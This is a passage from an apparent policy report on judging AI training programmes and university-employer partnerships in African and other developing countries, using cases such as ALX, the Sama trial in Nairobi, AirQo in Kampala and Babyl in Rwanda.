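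Buying from a local company may not remove the dependence either. Serpro's AI conference in November 2026 was about reducing Brazil's reliance on foreign technology without necessarily giving up foreign suppliers (Lobato, 2026, *Serpro debate soberania em inteligência artificial*). Serpro also has a partnership with MeetKai Brasil to develop a national "sovereign" AI platform, with expected revenue of R$31.4 million over five years. *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that on 2 December the federal audit court let the partnership proceed while it investigates a complaint from WideLabs, a Brazilian competitor. But WideLabs itself relies on the American company Oracle for cloud services and computing power (Queiroz, *WideLabs questiona IA soberana do Serpro*).

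A city can reasonably accept this dependence for coding and drafting, because the alternative is often no help at all. For a service that patients rely on every day, the city should keep a second model that its own staff have tested on local cases, even if that model is somewhat worse.

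## Choosing and judging training programmes

Even a city that relies heavily on AI tools needs people who can test a system on local cases and who know the service well enough to act on the results. Plenty of programmes offer this training, many of them free. It is harder to find out which ones work, because most report how many people they reached but not what those people could do afterwards.

### What a programme can report

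A programme can report six kinds of result, each closer than the last to what a hospital or city government wants:

1. Enrolment: people signed up.
2. Completion: they finished the course.
3. Tested skill: they can do something they couldn't do before, such as find a planted fault in an X-ray system.
4. A job: they have work some months later.
5. A job that uses the skill.
6. A working system: an AI system runs properly and would not have done so without them.

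Numbers usually shrink at every step between enrolment and a working system, so a programme with a million enrolments may have produced very few working systems. Programmes for staff who already have jobs are better judged by tested skill and working systems than by employment rates, since these staff were employed before the training. Completing a course is not enough evidence of skill. In Ghana's X-ray project, one test question would have revealed how many health workers were unsure of the threshold.

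India's iGOT Karmayogi, an online learning platform for civil servants, reports enrolment and completion. According to the World Bank's 2026 report, it has more than 15 million registered users and over 4,000 courses in 16 languages, and more than 1.3 million people have completed AI-related courses. That is about 9% of registered users, but it isn't a completion rate, since most of the others may never have started an AI course. India also links course completion to officials' annual appraisals, which probably leads more of them to finish but also gives them a reason to click through a course without learning much.

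The World Bank, citing Microsoft, reports that more than 78,000 learners at vocational colleges in Kenya have achieved "AI fluency" through short, intensive bootcamps, but it mentions no test or pass mark. Microsoft sells AI and helped to create a national centre for AI training in Kenya, so it has an interest in defining fluency generously. Until somebody publishes the test, a planner should treat the 78,000 only as people who completed a course.

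Nigeria's 3 Million Technical Talent scheme (3MTT) has begun to report jobs. Its pilot phase trained more than 135,000 people and another 1.8 million are in its pipeline, according to Godfrey's *1.8 million Nigerians in digital skills pipeline as 3MTT enters scale-up phase* (2026). The government credits the scheme with 15,000 "job and career pathways". Launch Base Africa's *Nigeria's Tech Paradox* (2026) divides 15,000 by 135,000 and calls the result, 11%, a placement rate.

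A placement rate is the share of a programme's graduates who have a job at a stated time after it ends. A "pathway" could be an internship or an introduction, and the government gives no date by which people had to be in work. The 11% could also be too low if the count leaves out graduates who found jobs by themselves. Condia's *FG launches 3MTT impact challenge to track jobs outcomes* describes a new effort to find out whether the training leads to work, so the government evidently wants better data.

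The African Development Bank's course for public officials started only in September 2026, so it has had little time to produce results. allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026) describes free, self-paced online classes, including some on AI basics, leadership and using AI in procurement. Stanford University Online and SDA Bocconi, an Italian business school, developed the training. Google helps provide the platform and content and also sells AI to governments, so officials should perhaps get independent advice before buying any.

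Enrolment figures alone are even less informative. Whitehead (2026), in *AI Micro-Credential Enrolments Nearly Double in Ghana and Nigeria, Coursera Report Finds*, reports that enrolments rose 95% in Ghana and 93% in Nigeria over a year, but gives no results beyond enrolment.

The programmes also teach different skills. *Governments as Users* distinguishes basic digital literacy, AI literacy (knowing what AI can do and how to interpret its output) and the competence to use AI in a particular task, which includes knowing when to overrule it. Mass courses for officials mostly teach AI literacy. Staff at the X-ray clinics in Manila needed task-specific competence, which they learned on the job from a colleague who had used the software.

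### Why an 85% placement rate is not an effect

ALX, a training organisation backed by the Mastercard Foundation, runs low-cost technology courses across Africa. According to the World Bank's 2026 report, ALX South Africa "helped 85 percent of its graduates find employment". ALX South Africa's press release *Silicon Savannah* (MyPressportal, 2024) gives the same figure for employment within six months.

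The 85% figure probably covers ALX as a whole, not just South Africa. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports the same percentage for all of ALX, alongside the same total of 85,000 learners.

Even if the 85% is accurate, it does not measure the programme's effect, which is the difference between the outcomes of the people ALX trained and what those outcomes would have been without the training. Some graduates would have found jobs anyway, and the press release has no comparison group for estimating how many.

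ALX's graduates would probably do better than average in any job market. They needed a laptop and an internet connection, paid a fee of R3,000 to R8,000, chose to apply, and finished the course. The 85% is therefore probably less impressive than it looks beside South Africa's youth unemployment rate of 43.4%, which the release mentions.

A programme's placement rate also depends on whether it is calculated for all starters or only for graduates. If only half of those who start a course finish it, a placement rate of 85% among graduates is 42.5% among starters.

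ALX now gives a lower figure, saying that 63% of its graduates find employment within six months. TechTrendsKE's *ALX Reports 347,000 Graduates as African AI Market Heads to $16.5bn* (2026) repeats this and adds that nearly 258,000 graduates have moved into employment, which would be 74% of all graduates. That number seems to include people who never took a course. ALX counts 154,300 graduates in wage jobs, 43,400 who freelance or run businesses, and 60,100 jobs created by its entrepreneurs, which add up to 257,800. Without the jobs created for other people, the share is 57%.

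The drop from 85% to 63% doesn't necessarily mean the courses got worse. ALX has about four times as many graduates as in 2024, and it may have reached people with poorer prospects or changed how it counts.

ALX also tracks salaries before and after its programmes. This is better than a placement rate alone, but young people's pay tends to rise as they get older, so a before-and-after comparison will usually overstate the course's effect.

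The same problem affects the *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2025) of Generation, a charity that trains people in 17 countries. It reports that 90% of learners are unemployed when they join and 83% have jobs within six months of finishing, but many unemployed people find work in that time without training. Generation deserves some credit for checking again after two to five years, when 76% were employed. Laboratoria's *We empower women's employability in Latin America* gives a placement rate of 73% for its job-oriented programmes. Nobody can rank ALX, Generation and Laboratoria on these numbers, because they train different people in different job markets.

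### The cost of an additional job

Using a comparison group can greatly change the estimated cost per job. In an invented example, a programme trains 1,000 people at $500 each, and 850 of them have jobs a year later. In a similar group of 1,000 people who did not take the course, 750 have jobs. The programme therefore produced 100 additional jobs at $5,000 each, whereas dividing the $500,000 total by all 850 jobs would give only $588 per job.

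Now suppose that a second programme costs the same but recruits people who have more trouble finding work.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trainees with jobs | 850 | 600 |
| Comparison group with jobs | 750 | 400 |
| Cost per trainee with a job | $588 | $833 |
| Additional jobs | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per additional job | $5,000 | $2,500 |

A ministry that chose by placement rate would pick Programme A and get half as many additional jobs for its money. Paying providers for each placement makes this worse, because the easiest way to earn the payment is to recruit people who would have found work anyway. South Africa's Jobs Boost Outcomes Fund has reported 1,603 young people placed in jobs and 1,247 who kept them for three months. Checking after three months is better than counting first days at work, but providers still have an incentive to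 pick people who are easy to place.

The $5,000 figure is an estimate. With 1,000 people in each group, the usual margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so Programme A might have produced anywhere from 65 additional jobs at $7,700 each to 135 at $3,700 each. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 11 points, and the same percentages would be compatible with no effect.

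Trainees may also take jobs that other people would have got. If this happened with 40 of the 100 additional jobs, the city would gain only 60, at a cost of $8,333 each.

A health department looking for technicians also needs to know how many of the jobs use the skill. Suppose 150 of Programme A's trainees end up in such jobs, compared with 100 in the comparison group. The programme has then produced 50 additional skilled workers at $10,000 each. That could still be good value, since a single six-month vacancy that stopped the X-ray system cost about $33,000 in the earlier estimate for 40 clinics.

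### Training with and without a job at the end: Sama in Nairobi

The comparison group has to resemble the trainees, and assigning places by lottery is the most reliable way to achieve this. Researchers did this in Nairobi with Sama, a company whose workers label images and other data that clients such as Google use to train AI.

*Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) reports a trial of a free course called AI 101, which ran for five hours a day over ten days. Despite its name, the course mainly taught basic digital skills, skills for outsourced digital work, and how to look for a job. The applicants were young people on low incomes with a secondary school certificate and good English. About 60% were unemployed.

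The lottery divided 1,115 applicants into three groups. A control group of 281 got nothing, 286 got only the course, and 548 got the course and a job referral to Sama. Referred applicants still had to pass Sama's selection process, and about half of them worked there at some point. The jobs paid about $301 a month with benefits, roughly 2.5 times the formal minimum wage.

Interviewers telephoned the participants after about 16 months and again after about two and a half years. The last two columns of the table give differences from the control group.

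| Outcome | Control group | Course only | Course and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, 16 months (shillings) | 11,716 | −596 | +3,485 |
| Monthly earnings, 2.5 years (shillings) | 13,440 | +2,033 | +4,973 |
| Unemployed, 16 months | 35% | +6 points | −10 points |
| Unemployed, 2.5 years | 30% | −1 point | −10 points |
| Weekly hours worked, 2.5 years | 27.3 | +0.7 | +6.0 |

The course with a referral raised earnings by 37% after two and a half years, with increases of 60% for women and 26% for men. The differences in the course-only column are all small enough to be due to chance. On another measure of earnings, which gives less weight to the highest earners, the course-only group was clearly worse off than the control group at 16 months. The men in the course-only group later recovered, but the women did not.

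Atkin and colleagues think the course raised people's hopes of a technical job without giving them a way to get one. Some trainees held out for digital work, then settled for jobs in other industries. They may instead have been waiting for Sama, because the organisers had told them they could apply after about a year. Atkin and colleagues checked this by looking at people whose first interview came more than 12 or 15 months after they joined. If those people had been waiting for Sama and given up, their earnings should have recovered, but their earnings were even lower.

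The prospect of a job also increased participation in the training. Attendance was 10 percentage points higher among people with a referral than among those without one, and completion was 14 points higher.

Nobody in the trial got a referral without the course, which is an important gap. Most of the benefit could have come from Sama's well-paid jobs, and Sama might have been able to teach new recruits the same things in their first fortnight. The results at 16 months also need some caution, because people in the referral group were about 30 percentage points less likely to answer that survey. Many were busy at work. By the final survey, their response rate was about the same as the control group's.

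These figures also show how a placement rate can overstate a programme's effect. At the end, about 80% of the referral group were not unemployed, compared with about 70% of the control group. The programme could have advertised the 80%, although its effect was about ten percentage points.

### Coding, LinkedIn and vocational courses

Coding is closer than data labelling to the work of connecting a hospital's records to an AI system. *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak) studied an intensive part-time coding course for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. The course had more applicants than places, and a lottery decided who received a place and a scholarship for most of the fees. An earlier registration of the trial, *The Role of Skills and Peers in Closing the Gender Gap* (Aramburu, 2020), puts the scholarship at 60 to 80% of the cost. It also describes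 a plan to encourage some women to team up with a female classmate, to see whether that helped.

The course improved the women's coding skills, so the evidence for it is better than for programmes that report only completions. But the follow-up came shortly after the course ended, so it cannot show whether coding jobs lasted. In Nairobi, the results at 16 months were quite different from those at two and a half years.

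Much shorter training can also help people find work. Wheeler, Garlick and colleagues (2021), in *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities*, found that teaching jobseekers to use LinkedIn raised employment by 7 percentage points, and that the effect lasted at least a year. The jobseekers seem to have used the site mainly to learn about employers. If a city's young programmers also struggle to learn about employers, a lesson on finding them might be better value than another coding course.

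A programme can also improve people's working lives without adding any jobs. In a Ghanaian trial by Frohnweiler et al. (2026), vocational training had no effect on whether people worked but improved the quality of their jobs. The cost-per-job calculation leaves out this benefit, so it should not be the only measure. Frohnweiler et al. also showed the results to people with a stake in the programme, who remained more optimistic than the evidence justified. This is a good reason to agree on what would count as failure before seeing the results.

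Trials of training programmes are no longer rare in Africa. *Employment Effects of Skills Trainings in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Beber, Lakemann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed those from 2019 to 2024 and noted a significant increase in their number. These trials show donors and ministries that such programmes can be tested.

### How far these trials apply to AI work

The trials in Nairobi, Buenos Aires and Bogotá apply only partly to a hospital or city government that wants to use AI. Sama's workers prepared data for other companies' systems, which is a small part of building AI and gives little practice in operating or auditing it. The coding course taught a skill that hospitals need, but a beginner who has just finished it would still need considerably more experience before managing a live connection to patients' records.

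Both trials also began in the 2010s, before AI agents could write and repair software. An employer who would have hired a junior programmer in 2019 might now give some of the same work to an agent, so a coding course could lead to fewer jobs today. But agents also let beginners do more, and these trials can't show whether coding courses now lead to more jobs or fewer.

The outcomes also differ, because the researchers measured what happened to the trainees, whereas a hospital wants to know what happened to its system. The interests of trainees and employers can conflict. The World Bank cites American research in which workers who learned skills useful in many jobs earned significantly more than those who trained for occupations that use a lot of AI. A technician may therefore be better off with a general computing course, while the clinic would prefer someone who knows its X-ray software.

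Training works better when it comes with a job, and this is the lesson most likely to apply elsewhere. A technician who already has a post at a clinic and will use the software the following week resembles the people Sama hired. Training several hundred jobseekers in AI before any employer has created posts for them risks producing the same results as in the course-only group. This lesson rests mainly on one trial in one city, but it is a better guide than any of the enrolment figures.

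### Pakistan's workshops for senior officials

Senior officials decide what to fund, so training them can affect AI systems they will never operate. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) tested this in *AI Education as State Capacity*, a randomised trial of AI workshops for Pakistan's deputy ministers. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023) describes these deputy ministers as career officials who enter through a competitive examination and advise the prime minister and cabinet.

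In *Training Policymakers in AI*, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021) registered a trial that would divide 300 officials into three groups of 100. One group would attend a workshop on the benefits of AI for policy, another a workshop on its dangers, and the third would get no training. The registered dates were two days in November 2021.

As mentioned earlier, the AI training raised digitisation funding and untrained subordinates' support for AI. It also made the officials themselves more willing to use AI, and citizens on an online platform rated them higher for effort, especially in land disputes. In contrast, training in what Mehmood and colleagues call "AI fairness activism" lowered officials' willingness to use AI, their funding for digitisation and their ratings from citizens.

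This is impressive for such a short course, and a budget is closer to a working system than a certificate is. But the World Bank's account does not give the amounts, so a city cannot use it to calculate a return. More spending on digitisation also does not mean that any system worked, and an official who learned about unfair algorithms and then cut a budget may have been right to do so. The registration named officials' views of AI and their policy decisions as the main outcomes and did not list subordinates' attitudes or citizens' ratings, so the findings on those two are more tentative.

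The change among subordinates makes this sort of training harder to evaluate. If trained officials influence untrained ones in the same office, comparing the two will understate the training's effect. A city running a similar trial should choose whole departments rather than individual officials by lottery.

Pakistan has since moved to much larger programmes. Associated Press of Pakistan's *10,000 govt officials receiving training in AI skills* describes one under the national AI policy, and The Express Tribune reports plans to extend AI training to mid-career and senior officers. The trial supports training the senior officers, but gives much less reason to train all 10,000 officials, most of whom presumably don't control a budget.

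### Operating and auditing AI

There appear to be no randomised trials of training people to operate or audit AI systems. The case for such courses therefore rests on experience, such as the forgotten thresholds in Ghana, and on trials of other kinds of training.

Programmes that follow demand from students are unlikely to fill this gap. Caribou's *Strengthening Young Africa's AI Skills* draws on interviews with 332 young people in seven African countries and with 20 experts. The young people wanted to learn how to earn money with AI, but many did not ask for training in bias, privacy and the limits of AI, which the experts considered critical. The interviews do not represent all young Africans, but it is plausible that few people would pay for an auditing course when hardly any employers advertise for auditors.

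A city could run its own small trial of operator training. Suppose a health department plans to train the staff of 40 clinics but can manage only 20 at a time. It chooses the first 20 by lot. Three months after their training, it gives all 40 clinics a copy of the X-ray software set to the wrong threshold, separate from the live system, and asks staff to check it. Suppose staff find the fault at 14 of the trained clinics and 6 of the others. If training made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance only about one time in 40. The department could then train the remaining clinics with some confidence. If the gap were small, it could change the course.

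Auditors are harder to test this way because a city needs few of them. A department could still give candidates an old set of X-rays with laboratory results and see whether they can work out how many cases the software missed.

### A checklist for buyers

A city or hospital that pays for training can ask the provider for five things. The evidence is better for some than for others.

1. An entry test. Many of the young people Caribou interviewed could not practise with AI because they had trouble with web browsers, files or email, so an AI course would have started in the wrong place. Repeating the test at the end shows what they learned. Testing large numbers is feasible: the researchers behind *Job Search and Hiring with Two-sided Limited Information About Workseekers' Skills* (2021) assessed 6,891 young South Africans in six general skills, using tools adapted from those of placement agencies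 and large firms. The city should make sure the provider does not use the test simply to turn away people who need more help.

2. Practice on real systems. The case for this is sensible but rests mostly on expert opinion. At Hello Tractor, an agricultural company described by Caribou, trained staff check the AI's advice before farmers see it, and a course could give trainees real examples of such advice to correct. Practice needn't be expensive. In the course that Gomes designed for civil servants in Brazil's Federal District, free versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can serve as assistants that answer from an office's own legal documents. Participants learn to switch off the setting that lets providers train on their conversations. Even so, nobody should practise with patients' records on a free account.

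3. A commitment from an employer. This has the best evidence, from Sama. The commitment should name the number of posts, the pay and the starting date, since a letter of general support costs an employer nothing. For existing staff, the equivalent is a manager's promise of time to use the skill and access to the system. University courses and apprenticeships need similar promises.

4. Follow-up after at least a year. In another Nairobi trial, young women who received either a package of training and other support or a cash grant had much higher incomes seven to ten months later, but the gains disappeared in the second year. The provider should also report how many people answered the survey. If 1,000 people start a course, 500 reply and 400 of those have jobs, the provider can advertise 80%, but the true share could be anything from 40% to 90%.

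5. A comparison group. When a course has more applicants than places, a lottery supplies one for little more than the cost of the follow-up calls. Nigeria's 3MTT could do this easily: Confiance reports 160,000 people trained so far and 1.87 million more registered. Small courses should compare test results instead of earnings. The Sama trial needed at least 256 people in each group to detect a 25% rise in income, but with 100 in each, a pass rate of 60% among trainees and 30% among the others would be a clear difference.

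Few providers will be able to offer all five. A buyer who has to compromise should insist on the employer's commitment and a final practical test, since a city can arrange both within weeks and without a researcher.

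## Setting up partnerships between universities and employers

Employers that promise jobs to a course's graduates usually want a say in what the course teaches, and universities have good reasons to agree. According to the World Bank's 2026 report, university and vocational courses in developing countries are often five to ten years out of date and favour theory over practice, and only 31% of African universities offer dedicated AI programmes.

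Both figures are less reliable than they look. The first comes from a 2023 book on vocational training, so it may describe technical colleges better than universities. The survey of African universities mentioned earlier suggests that more than half had updated their ICT curricula in the previous five years.

The World Bank cites its own *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* for the 31%. The figure probably comes from *Digital Skills for Africa*, a study the World Bank had not yet published, because the Bank credits that study for the report's other figures on African universities. The Bank describes the study as covering sub-Saharan Africa, so the 31% may leave out North Africa, where universities seem to be further ahead.

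The other 69% may still teach some AI. AcademicJobs' *Overview of the Groundbreaking TUT-Intel AI Study* summarises research by a South African university and the chipmaker Intel. It reports that undergraduate AI degrees are scarce in Africa and that most AI teaching is at master's level, in computer science departments. A hospital that needs a data engineer can hire from those departments.

Whitehead (2026), in *Southern Africa’s AI Skills Gap Is About Experience, Not Degrees*, reports that technology leaders in the region attribute the gap more to a lack of workplace experience than to a shortage of graduates. If they are right, much of the remedy depends on employers, because universities need them to provide that experience.

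### What students and professionals ask for

*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) surveyed students and professionals in Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia. When asked what would make AI education more effective, 76% chose industry partnerships and internships, 69% better computing facilities, 68% financial aid and 67% hands-on projects. About half said costs kept them out of AI courses, and nearly half did not know which programmes were available. Some partnerships could therefore achieve a good deal just by advertising existing programmes.

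The survey had only 156 responses, which the team collected online through university networks. Nearly 58% came from Ghana, while only about eight people responded from Kenya, none of them students, and about six from Zambia. Aryee and colleagues suggest that Zambia's emphasis on computer vision might reflect demand from farming, surveillance or medicine, but so few responses are weak evidence for this. Microsoft, which sells AI, funded the work.

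The summary also overstates one result, that most people who rated their AI courses very relevant to industry felt well prepared for jobs. In the detailed results, only 28% of that group agreed that they were prepared, while 41% were neutral and 22% disagreed. Even if everyone else in the group strongly agreed, the total would be 37%. Among those who rated their courses somewhat relevant, 23% agreed. A more relevant course may therefore add only a little confidence, and these answers don't measure skill.

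### Four kinds of partnership

The table gives the usual arrangements, though individual agreements vary.

| Partnership | Who pays | Who sets the content | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded course | The company | Mostly the company | The company usually keeps the teaching material |
| Joint degree | Governments, donors and students | The universities | The universities, and sometimes the students |
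| Apprenticeship | The employer, often with public money | The employer and the college | The employer owns the work |
| University laboratory that builds a system for a city | Research grants, sometimes the city | The laboratory and the city | Whoever the agreement names |

Company-funded courses are quick to set up but rarely produce engineers. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2025), found that private organisations in Africa most commonly teach basic and foundational digital skills. A city could use such a course to teach clerks to use an AI tool, but it would need one of the other arrangements to get someone who can repair it.

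University laboratories can build things that no company sells, but their timetable differs from a city's. A doctoral student needs a new result within a few years, while a city needs the same system to work every day for ten years. The World Bank lists such differences as a common difficulty between universities and firms, along with unclear ownership when public money has paid for the university's share. A city should settle ownership before the work starts, and at least secure the right to use and change the software if the laboratory closes.

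### AirQo in Kampala

AirQo, an air-quality project at Makerere University in Kampala, is an example of a laboratory that builds a system for a city. It dates from 2015 (Okure and Lubisa, *Advances in adapting low-cost sensors for sustainable air quality monitoring*). Its sensors measure fine airborne particles (PM2.5), and its software uses machine learning to forecast local pollution. Students developed the monitor, according to the Ugandan magazine The Independent (2023), and they also help install the sensors on buildings and motorcycle taxis (Google, *Meet the man on a mission to clean up Africa’s air*).

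Each AirQo sensor costs $150, according to Bizcommunity, compared with about $30,000 for the imported monitors that Kampala used before. City officials said the imported monitors often broke down because they were not designed for local conditions.

However, the cheap sensors need more checking. Okure, who works on the project, warns that such sensors can overstate PM2.5 by up to five times if they are not properly maintained. The Conversation reports that AirQo's data put Kampala's particle levels at about five times the World Health Organization's guidelines. An error that large could make air that just met the guideline look as bad as Kampala's average.

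To correct a sensor, technicians place it beside an accurate reference monitor and compare the readings. If the monitor reads 40 and the sensor reads 60, the software multiplies the sensor's readings by two-thirds. If dust later makes the sensor read 80 in the same air, the corrected reading is 53, a third too high. The software is working as designed, but someone has to clean the sensor or work out a new correction. Real corrections usually also allow for humidity and temperature.

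AirQo probably does most of this work, since its team makes and installs the monitors and runs the software. Kampala's city authority became a partner, and *Airqo partners with KCCA to install air quality monitors in Makindye division* (Kazibwe, 2022) describes a plan for ten monitors in one part of the city. Under this arrangement, people who know the equipment well handle repairs, but the city depends on a university team that itself depends partly on grants. Google chose AirQo as one of 20 grant winners from more than 2,600 applicants, so few cities can count on similar help.

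The sensors are a small part of the cost. A city might buy 100 of them for $15,000. A technician to look after them would cost $12,000 a year, based on the $800 a month in the earlier budget plus 25% for pensions and other expenses. A half-time data analyst would cost another $10,500 a year. Over five years, staff would cost $112,500, so a grant that paid only for the sensors would cover about 12% of the total. Nairobi has more than 50 low-cost sensors and two reference stations, and the Clean Air Fund, a charity, says the city still needs better tools for managing the network.

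A city should also check who owns a project and which organisation can commit to a long service contract or to sharing designs and data. The Independent calls AirQo a company, whereas ITWeb Africa's *AI helps African universities tackle air pollution* calls it a research initiative at Makerere. A company might find it easier to sign a long contract, while a university might be more willing to share its designs and data.

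AirQo's stated mission covers air-quality data and cleaner air, not training, so it would be unfair to judge the project mainly by its students' careers. But its students have had the kind of practice that employers say graduates lack. AirQo could trace its former students fairly cheaply to find out how many now build or run systems in Kampala.

### Master's degrees in Kigali

The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of postgraduate institutes, launched a master's degree in machine intelligence in Kigali in 2018 with funding from Google and Facebook. Carnegie Mellon University, based in Pittsburgh, awards its own degrees at a campus in the same city. Both recruit from many African countries, so saying that a graduate "stayed" can mean that they stayed in Kigali, returned to their home country or remained somewhere in Africa.

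A programme's apparent value can depend heavily on which meaning it uses. Suppose a hypothetical degree costs $30,000 per student and has 100 graduates a year, for a total of $3 million.

| Where graduates work three years later | Number | Cost per graduate in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Africa | 75 | $40,000 |
| In the host city | 20 | $150,000 |
| In the host city's public sector | 5 | $600,000 |

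This programme might suit a donor that wants more AI specialists in Africa, but the host city's health department would do better to sponsor one of its own engineers and keep a post open for that person. Before paying for places, a city should ask for all three counts, the number of graduates the programme could not trace, and the full cost per student, including scholarships.

Graduates who emigrate can still help their home country. The World Bank notes that emigrants mentor start-ups, invest in them and sometimes return, and that such links helped India's technology industry to grow. Graduates who stay to teach may be even more valuable. If ten of the 100 graduates became lecturers and each taught 40 students a year, together they would teach 400. Producing lecturers is probably the best argument for spending public money on an expensive degree, although it depends on universities keeping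 them.

### SENAI and apprenticeships

Brazil's national industrial training service, SENAI, designs courses together with industry and enrols 2.2 million students a year, according to the World Bank. Industrial firms finance it largely through a compulsory levy on their payrolls. Firms often hesitate to train people whom a competitor may then hire, and the levy reduces this problem because the competitor has paid for training too. South Africa has a similar arrangement, in which employers, unions and the government jointly run training authorities for each sector.

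SENAI's 2.2 million students a year equal roughly 1% of Brazil's population. Many are probably on short courses, so the figure is a poor guide to how many become technicians, let alone AI technicians. The World Bank credits SENAI with raising employment, citing a 2016 study by Carlos Villalobos Barría and Stephan Klasen. That study predates today's AI tools, so it supports SENAI's general approach but not any particular AI course.

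Designing courses with industry leaves out employers outside it. A committee of manufacturers may never discuss a hospital's need for someone to connect patient records. A city could try designing courses with employers on a small scale by inviting its hospitals, revenue office and local software firms to review one computing course each year. The larger employers might dominate this committee, so the college should ask each member for a real task that new staff find difficult and build the exercises around those tasks.

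Apprenticeships need less organisation. Suppose a health department takes two computing students for a year at $500 a month each, and its data engineer spends a fifth of the week teaching them. The students cost $12,000 and the engineer's time costs $5,400. If one student then takes a permanent post, the department has spent $17,400 on a recruit who already knows its systems. That is slightly less than the $18,900 net cost, estimated earlier, of covering a six-month vacancy with a contractor, and the students will also have done some useful work.

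The drawback is that somebody has to teach the apprentices. A department without a data engineer cannot train one this way, so it would first have to place its apprentices with a firm or another department.

### Google.org's plan for ten universities

A $1.1 million programme funded by Google.org, Google's charitable arm, began in Nigeria in August 2026. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the FATE Foundation, a Nigerian charity, is running it with AIMS as part of a wider effort that includes Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The programme will work with ten universities to train lecturers, teaching assistants, and science and engineering students in their last two years. The organisers aim to train more than 30,000 students in advanced AI and to make the material a permanent part of degree courses.

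These are plans, and the results are not yet known. If both figures cover the whole programme, it has about $37 per student, too little to buy computers for many of them. The money could go further if most of it is spent training lecturers who then teach the course for years. The plan to include the material in ordinary degrees is therefore the programme's most promising feature. Whether the universities still teach the course in 2029 will matter more than how many students attend in the first year.

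### How partnerships go wrong

A company that funds a course has good reason to build it around its own products. This can help a clinic that already uses those products and needs staff who know them. But if graduates can use nothing else, their employer will find it harder to change supplier. A university can guard against this by having students repeat one major exercise with a competitor's tool or an open model. It should also keep the right to edit the teaching material after the company stops paying.

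A partnership can also lead lecturers to leave a university, because it introduces them to employers that pay more. The World Bank reports that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish research earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. Few lecturers in Lagos or Kampala will get such an offer, but a much smaller one may be enough to make them leave. If a programme trains 20 lecturers and a fifth of those remaining leave each year, about ten will be left after three years.

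Lecturers who leave for local firms keep their skills in the city, and some will hire their former students. But North American research cited by the World Bank found that students were less likely to start AI businesses if their universities had lost lecturers to industry. Universities might keep more lecturers by offering part-time posts that let them work for a company one or two days a week. Training at least two people to teach each course would limit the damage when one leaves.

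Projects also tend to end when their grants do. A laboratory may lose its technicians while its sensors are still on rooftops, or a university may drop a course because nobody pays for the computing it uses. The partners should agree at the start who will pay in the first year after the grant. If nobody will, a smaller project that the city can afford is probably better.

### What an evaluation would have to measure

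Good evidence on these partnerships in Africa is hard to find. *Digital Skills, Innovation, and Economic Transformation*, by Salmi, Amegah and Shinde, examines what African universities could contribute, but its successful examples come from Asia, Australia, Europe and North America. The universities in those examples often have employers nearby that can take hundreds of interns, while a university in a smaller African city may not.

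Evaluators of a partnership should first find out what happened to the students. As with any training programme, this requires a practical test, a later follow-up and a comparison group. They should also ask employers whether they would have hired the same people without the partnership.

It should then look at what the partnership left behind. For a course, this means checking whether, two or three years after the grant ends, the university still teaches it, has updated it and has kept the lecturers. For a system like AirQo, it means measuring how many sensors send usable data, how far their readings differ from those of a reference monitor and how long repairs take, and checking whether the city has changed any decision because of the data.

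The organisers of Google.org's programme could test its effect at little cost by starting in stages. Five of the ten universities, chosen at random, would begin in the first year and the other five in the second. At the end of the first year, final-year students at all ten would take the same practical test. The comparison should use each university's average score, because students at one university share lecturers and equipment. Five universities can be chosen from ten in 252 ways, so if the course made no difference, the chance that all five early starters would score higher than all five late ones, or all lower, would be 2 in 252, or less than 1%. The late starters would lose a year, but the organisers may not have enough trainers to begin everywhere at once anyway.

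## How systems fail when local staff cannot maintain them

An AI system needs repairs, updates and checks for as long as people rely on it, whereas graduates of an AI course keep what they learned even if the university drops the course when its grant runs out. When nobody maintains the system, it can fail in three ways.

The supplier may leave because it goes bankrupt, loses interest or quarrels with the buyer, and the service can then stop within weeks. The first sign is usually a change at the supplier, such as heavy losses, a failed merger or a support desk that stops answering.

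Maintenance may stop even while the supplier is still in business. Equipment then breaks down piece by piece, so the first sign is a list of faults that grows every month.

A system may also become less accurate, through drift or a software update, while still appearing to work. The first sign is often a small one, such as the laboratory confirming fewer of the cases the software flags, or a nurse remarking that it keeps picking the wrong people.

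A lack of local skills can cause any of these failures, but so can a lack of money, a contract dispute or a change of government. Babyl in Rwanda and the Safe City cameras in Lahore each had more than one of these problems, so they are useful for separating the causes.

### Babyl and the collapse of its British parent

Babyl was a telephone health service that the British company Babylon Health started in Rwanda in 2016. Patients dialled a short code on any mobile phone and registered with a national ID number. A triage nurse called back to assess the symptoms, a doctor or senior nurse gave a consultation by phone, and the patient received a code by text message for any medicine or laboratory test. Telemedicine ABC's *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, a page by former Babyl staff who now sell similar services, describes these steps. The government entered a ten-year partnership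 with the company in March 2020, according to the Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020).

Very little of this was AI. Babylon launched an AI triage tool in Rwanda only in late 2021, about five years after it started the phone service. The tool asked patients about their symptoms, and HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022) describes how the company adapted it to the local language, diseases and routes through the health system. The phone menus, text messages, call centre and insurance checks used ordinary technology and could have kept running without the AI tool.

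Babyl's trouble began abroad with its owner, Babylon, which made an operating loss of $369.8 million in 2022, as allAfrica reports. The New York Stock Exchange delisted Babylon at the end of June 2023, and a rescue merger collapsed on 7 August. That day, Babylon told staff by email that it would wind down Babyl while looking for a new owner, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda*. Rwanda's health minister met the head of Babyl the same day to draw up a contingency plan.

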